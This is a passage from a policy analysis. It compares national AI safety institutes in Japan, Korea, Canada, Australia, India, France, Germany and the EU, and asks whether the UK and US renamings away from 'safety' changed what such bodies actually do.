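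They also still use the old vocabulary. In June 2026 Australian officials added the network's new name to the Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), but the page still describes the second test as a study of how well models "follow safety rules".

### The missing drafts

The draft that Hersey and Yoo saw is the obvious place to look for the origin of the new name, especially if earlier versions survive with members' comments. Evidence that the US asked to remove "safety", or that another member warned the US might otherwise leave, would strongly support the signalling view. Minutes showing who objected to a rejected alternative, such as "International Network for AI Safety", would be almost as informative.

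Ten members probably received these papers. Several of those countries have freedom of information laws, so a request to the Canadian or Australian government might succeed even if the British government refused one.

Finding out whether the work changed requires different evidence. The members could say what became of the research on synthetic content and the plan for assessing risks, and whether they have run any joint tests since July 2025. If they ended those projects because of new priorities set in San Diego, the mission changed along with the name. If the projects had already run out of money or people by the summer of 2025, the new name only reflected the work that remained.

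## Bodies that kept the word "safety" or never used it

Most of the network's members kept their names when the network changed its own, so they can serve as a comparison group for the renamed bodies. For example, the UK institute did much more work on cyber-attacks in 2026 than in 2024, but AI models had also become much better at hacking. If bodies that still have "safety" in their names took up similar work, the UK institute would probably have done so under its old name too.

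Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India all have institutes with "safety" in their names, and none appears to have changed its name by December 2026. The Japanese and Korean institutes both used the word when they held a joint workshop in October, and the Canadian institute used it in July. The Australian institute opened only in June. IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, still lists the IndiaAI Safety Institute on its website.

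### Japan

Japan provides the best test because its government published a frank account of what its institute had been doing and what it should do next. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 inside IPA, a government technology agency, and had about 30 staff in March 2026, some part-time. In the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), "AI safety" includes fairness, privacy, transparency and the security of AI systems against attack. The institute's Japanese name spells the English word "safety" in Japanese script, and officials write "security" the same way, so they can avoid the confusion Zhao described in Chinese.

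J-AISI's best-known products were guides that explained to companies how to evaluate an AI system, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, check data and appoint a chief AI officer. Japan's Cabinet Office wrote in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan to strengthen the institute, that J-AISI had lacked the staff and money to do much else. It could not evaluate models itself. It had paid companies such as NEC to build a tool that checks for harmful output, then published the tool in its own name. It had not examined AI systems for backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's thinking. So although J-AISI had "safety" in its name, it did less in its first two years to test models for dangerous abilities than the British institute had done by May 2024.

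In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, cited growing anxiety about the safety of AI and told ministers to expand J-AISI. She asked for 200 staff, to match the British institute, and told the ministers to do everything possible for "AI security". J-AISI's extra funding rose from ¥380 million in the 2024 supplementary budget to ¥8.8 billion in the next one, though part of this was for another institute's robotics research. The Cabinet Office planned for 60 staff within a year and 100 within three. It gave J-AISI three missions: to help spread trustworthy AI products, to make Japanese industry more competitive through international standards, and to prevent AI-related events that threaten national security.

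These missions combine the British emphasis on security with the American emphasis on standards and innovation, and the Japanese government adopted them without renaming the institute.

The institute's work has begun to change too. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Akinai, 2026), an article about the workshop with Korea, lists cooperation agreements with Anthropic in October 2025 and OpenAI in May 2026. It also mentions a J-AISI test of how well models write programs for cyber-attacks. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2, which the US centre had assessed in July, scored 2.80 out of 16 on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. On the day of NIST's workshop on incidents in May 2026, J-AISI's chief researcher presented a way to extend the methods companies use after a cyber-attack to cover failures of AI systems (Nimura, 2026, *AI-IRS*). By July the institute had merged its six teams into three,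 one of which works on security (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026).

Takaichi's order greatly expanded J-AISI's security work, but the institute had already taken up the subject. A Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) presentation from July 2025, five months before the order, listed cybersecurity among the institute's research topics.

J-AISI also kept its work on bias and other social harms as it moved towards security. Its project to build tests for AI used in Japanese has eight working groups, according to Akinai. One covers bias, and others cover disinformation, harmful conversations with chatbots, jailbreaks and AI agents. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to help officials investigate discrimination by AI in education and hiring, the kind of subject that British ministers excluded.

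The law may soon move in the same direction. Japan's 2025 AI law was mainly meant to promote the use of AI. In November 2026, a government working group proposed requiring companies to take precautions and report to the government if their AI could help with cyber-attacks or with terrorism using chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026, *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る*). The rules would also cover foreign companies, and *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) suggests that officials had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

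Japan's Cabinet Office took the British and American renamings at face value, describing them under a heading about a new emphasis on "security" and "standards". It wrote that the British institute had shifted towards security and away from safety, which it explained as transparency, robustness and reliability. That overstates the change, since the institute's work on alignment and control grew after the renaming, and the Cabinet Office listed Britain's alignment fund on the same page. But the new name may have influenced the Japanese government, which was using the British institute as its model.

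### South Korea, Canada, Australia and India

The Korea AI Safety Institute belongs to ETRI, a government-funded electronics research institute. It started in late 2024 with eight staff and planned to have about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director*. Kim said that it was not a regulator and would make sure that safety rules did not stop Korean companies from expanding abroad, so helping industry was part of its purpose from the beginning. The institute evaluates AI systems, builds risk management frameworks and does basic research, and its policy section also responds to AI risks in national security. At the October workshop, its researchers described how they test models with attacks that use more than text, such as images or sound. The main change since 2024 is the Korean AI law that took effect in January 2026, which provides for an AI safety research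 institute, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported that the institute would oversee assessments of safety and trust. Removing "safety" from its name might require parliament to amend the law, which was not necessary in Britain or America.

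The Canadian AI Safety Institute has used the abbreviation CAISI since its launch in November 2024, seven months before the US centre adopted it. It funds researchers through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and also carries out projects for the government, including joint tests with other countries (Canadian AI Safety Institute, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). CIFAR's C$27 million programme awarded C$2.4 million in its first year (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). The programme was to start with current and emerging risks and leave aside the possibility that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*), which is one of the oldest worries in AI safety. In July 2025, however, Canada joined the Alignment Project (Government of Canada, 2025), and its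 institute began supporting alignment research through the British institute, which had dropped "safety" from its name.

Canada's government was also putting more weight on economic growth, and planned to prioritise AI's economic potential when it hosted the G7 summit (iNFOnews, 2025, *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*). But safety was already being linked to business at the institute's launch, when the head of an Alberta research centre said the programme would make Canada "the top destination for secure AI adoption" and attract investment (CIFAR, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). A briefing note for the AI minister in September 2025 called safety critical to public trust (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2025, *Question Period Note*). Narayan made much the same argument about trust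 when he announced the network's new name.

Australia adopted the word "safety" when others were dropping it. The government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, nine months after the British institute was renamed and two weeks before the network was. The institute opened on 2 June 2026. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, it tests new models, helps regulators respond to harm from AI and works on international rules. Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* reported at the time of the announcement that the institute would also help ensure companies obeyed Australian law. The website Failure First puts its budget at A$29.9 million.

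Australia founded its institute partly for economic reasons. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reported that officials described public trust as essential to building an Australian AI industry. But six weeks after the institute opened, the government created a separate *Office of AI* in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to handle standards for large data centres, copyright and investment. The institute therefore didn't have to take on the government's whole industrial policy, whereas Lutnick told the US centre to oppose foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards. The Australian institute is too new to have changed direction, but its name shows that at least one close American ally saw no need to avoid the word "safety" in late 2025.

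The IndiaAI Safety Institute works through a hub that connects universities, companies and ministries, and aims to develop safety approaches that suit poorer countries. It is not a member of the network. In December 2024, before the institute opened, the government told the upper house of parliament that it had chosen projects on subjects such as reducing bias, explaining AI decisions and removing information from trained models (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The official magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported eight projects in March 2026, so the programme does not seem to have moved towards national security. Its subjects include many that British ministers ruled out or that the 2024 institutes treated as marginal.

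India also used different words for its institute and its summit. It launched its safety institute in January 2025 (IndiaAI, 2025, *India Takes the Lead*) and named the summit it hosted a year later after "impact". Singh, in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, contrasts that summit with the one at Bletchley Park, which began as a conversation about existential risk. The institute kept the word "safety", so the summit's title alone is weak evidence that India had lost interest in AI safety.

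Singapore's AI Safety Institute also kept its name, and has helped lead all three of the network's joint tests. Singapore runs an international contest to find weaknesses in AI systems, and J-AISI took Japanese security companies to it in January 2026.

### France, Germany and the European Union

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, before Vance's speech in Paris and the British renaming. Its name already included "evaluation", which the network added to its own name that December, and *sécurité*, which can mean "safety" or "security" but which INESIA's members translated as "security". The members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a government office that analyses digital platforms, and the national testing laboratory, LNE. LNE gives INESIA's purposes as national security and public trust,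 and had already carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems when the institute opened (LNE, 2025). The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which reports to the prime minister, leads the institute (Indiplomacy).

INESIA has closer formal ties to defence than any of the six institutes that kept "safety", as one might expect from its name. But it belonged to a network of "AI safety institutes" for most of 2025, and the advice it published in 2026, on choosing evaluations on a small budget, would have suited any of those institutes. France also chose the name too early to have been following Britain's example. This slightly strengthens the case that "evaluation" and "security" were natural words for such a body even without pressure from Washington.

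On 8 June 2026, Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) explain in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that it began with staff from two existing agencies. The BSI covers security, and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy, covers safety. The institute will have no regulatory powers. Although its name includes both words, the exact scope of its work is still unsettled. The council's decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity, but the government has since promised a broader remit that includes the opportunities of AI. Experts have also proposed work on chemical and biological weapons and loss of control.

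The European Union's AI Office has neither word in its name, yet it joined the network's third test. It differs from the safety institutes mainly in its legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models. J-AISI put the Office's size at about 60 people in 2026, while Asia Business Daily's *Government Promoting AI, Only One Person in Charge of AI Law* reported in April 2025 that the EU had assigned 140 people to its AI law. The two figures probably count different teams.

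Europe also moved its policy towards industry, without renaming its office. Japan's Cabinet Office noted that in April 2025 the European Commission published a plan to make Europe a world leader in AI, and that in November it announced a 16-month delay to the rules for "high-risk" systems. The delay will probably matter more to people affected by those systems than renaming the office would have.

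### The International AI Safety Report

Britain commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the Bletchley summit, and the British institute has provided its secretariat under both of the institute's names. Yoshua Bengio led the first full edition, which came out in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*). A month later, Kyle cited it in the letter that explained why "security" was a better word for the institute. The second edition, published in February 2026, a year after the British renaming, kept "safety" in its title.

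The title was probably easy for the government to keep, because readers already knew it and independent scientists, not ministers, were responsible for the contents. Still, because the title stayed, it is less likely that Britain wanted to remove "safety" from everything it sponsored. The choice of "security" seems to have been specific to the institute.

### The comparison

The table compares these bodies with the two that changed their names.

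| Name in late 2026 | Mandate | Observed work | Main change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Research on serious AI risks | Tests of advanced models, research on alignment and control | More work on hacking and crime, none on bias |
| CAISSI (US, called CAISI until autumn 2026) | Voluntary standards, tests for national security risks | Guidance, published tests of Chinese models | More attention to rival countries and industry |
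| Japan AI Safety Institute | Standards, evaluation methods, international cooperation | Guides for companies, benchmarks, first tests of hacking ability | Large move towards security and industrial policy |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | Evaluation, research and policy | Frameworks, tests that use images and sound | Gained a basis in law |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research and guidance | Grants, advice to evaluators | Joined an alignment fund |
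| Australian AI Safety Institute | Testing, support for regulators | Opened in June 2026 | Too new to judge |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Safe AI suited to developing countries | Projects on bias, privacy and auditing | Little visible |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Testing and research | Joint tests, advice on testing whole applications | Little visible |
| INESIA (France) | National security and public trust | Evaluations, advice to evaluators | Founded in 2025 with "security" in its English name |
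| AI Safety and Security Institute (Germany) | Scientific advice, no regulation | Starting up | Founded in 2026, scope unsettled |
| AI Office (EU) | Enforcement of the AI Act | Regulation, part in joint tests | Some rules delayed |

Of the bodies that kept "safety" in their names, only Japan's clearly moved towards security and industrial policy, and it moved at least as far as the British institute. Canada's and India's changed much less. The names did not predict this difference. Government instructions and funding explain the Japanese change much better than the institute's name does.

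Bias is the only subject where the names seem to matter. Japan and India kept the word "safety" and work on bias, while Britain stopped when it dropped the word. But a new name alone doesn't seem to end this work, since British ministers had to exclude bias explicitly, and the US centre's consortium kept a group on it after two renamings.

### Problems with the comparison

Governments chose which institutes to rename, and the two they renamed, in Britain and America, already differed from the rest. Japan's Cabinet Office grouped those two separately because they test advanced models themselves, and described Canada, South Korea and Singapore as relying more on practical guidance and outside researchers. Bodies that study how models help with hacking or weapons have more reason to describe their work as security, and more to lose if Washington becomes hostile. The British and American institutes'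 later work might therefore have differed from that of the others even without the new names.

The bodies also influence one another. Japan used the British institute as its benchmark when expanding its own, after officials had concluded that the British were turning to security. If the British renaming helped to cause Japan's shift, then comparing Britain with Japan, which didn't rename its institute, will understate the effect of the new name. Takaichi's order didn't mention the renaming, though, and cyber-attacks using AI gave Japan another strong reason to act.

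Some governments had reasons to keep "safety" that were unrelated to what their institutes would study. Australia and Germany were fulfilling commitments from the Seoul summit in 2024, when "AI safety institute" was the usual term. Korea had put the word into law. These reasons don't show that any of the three governments cared more about accidents or loss of control than Britain did.

Budgets also make the comparison harder. J-AISI, with about 30 people, could hardly have tested models as the British institute did with around 200, whatever its government wanted. Small institutes tend to write guides and fund outside researchers because both cost less than testing models. Two institutes with the same priorities could therefore produce very different work. Ten or so bodies are too few to separate the effect of a name from the effects of money, law and the host ministry.
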